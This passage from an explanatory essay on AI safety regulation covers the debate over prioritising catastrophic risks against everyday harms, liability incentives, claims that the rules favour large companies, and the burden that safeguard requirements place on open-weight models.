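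Several companies instead judge risk relative to their competitors. This makes sense for a single company, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. But if they all do it, standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. The EU Code partly follows this logic, exempting a model from its rules on preventing model theft if a more capable one is already free to download.

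### Do rare weapons crowd out common harms?

Some critics think these efforts have the wrong priorities. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracted people from harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. These harms occur every day and have identifiable victims, whereas an AI-assisted epidemic has had none so far. The laws described above mostly don't cover harms that affect 50 or fewer people at a time.

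The evidence that concern about catastrophic AI risks displaces concern about immediate harms is weak. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. Displacement could still happen in a parliament, because legislators' time is more limited than voters' concern. It apparently didn't happen in California, where the governor signed a law on companion chatbots, with protections for users who talk about suicide, two weeks after signing SB 53.

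Defenders of prioritizing catastrophes argue that markets and courts handle frequent harms better than catastrophic ones. If a product injures a few people every month, victims sue, insurers raise their prices and the company learns what to fix. This works poorly for an epidemic, because the company would have no second chance to apply what it learned and could not pay for the harm. At GovAI's figure of $8.75 million per life, a million deaths are a loss of $8.75 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most 11% of that before it went bankrupt, so the threat of lawsuits gives it only about a ninth of the incentive for caution that the harm would justify.

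That argument supports special rules for catastrophes, but it is a weak reason to leave all other harms to the courts. Someone whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job may never find out why, and the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Frequent harms of this kind need regulation too. The defenders' argument applies to harms that are large, sudden and irreversible, and is little help in ranking the others.

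Another complaint is that these rules serve the largest AI companies. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying on the basis of exaggerated fears, and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meta was giving its models away at the time and had its own interest in avoiding restrictions. The American laws largely spare small firms, because the most demanding duties start at $500 million in revenue. But big companies' practices did shape the rules, since legislators in both states noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and then made this compulsory. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a policy under which leading developers would test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. A company that already does most of this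 would spend little to comply with such a law.

The burden on open models is harder to avoid. A developer that keeps its model private can add filters, check users' identities and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can do none of these things. Rules that require safeguards only a private model can have can therefore prevent the release of open models without mentioning them. Scientists would then be unable to run a capable model on their own computers, which matters most to those who handle confidential data or live where the big companies don't offer their services.

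To limit the damage to science, the EU Code encourages methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". One such method is to remove a small amount of dangerous material from the training data, which an open developer can do as well as a private one. This might make the model less useful to a few virologists, and a skilled user could perhaps teach the material back to it. Even this precaution is probably unnecessary for open models below the danger threshold, but developers of open models above it have to be right the first time because they can't undo a release.
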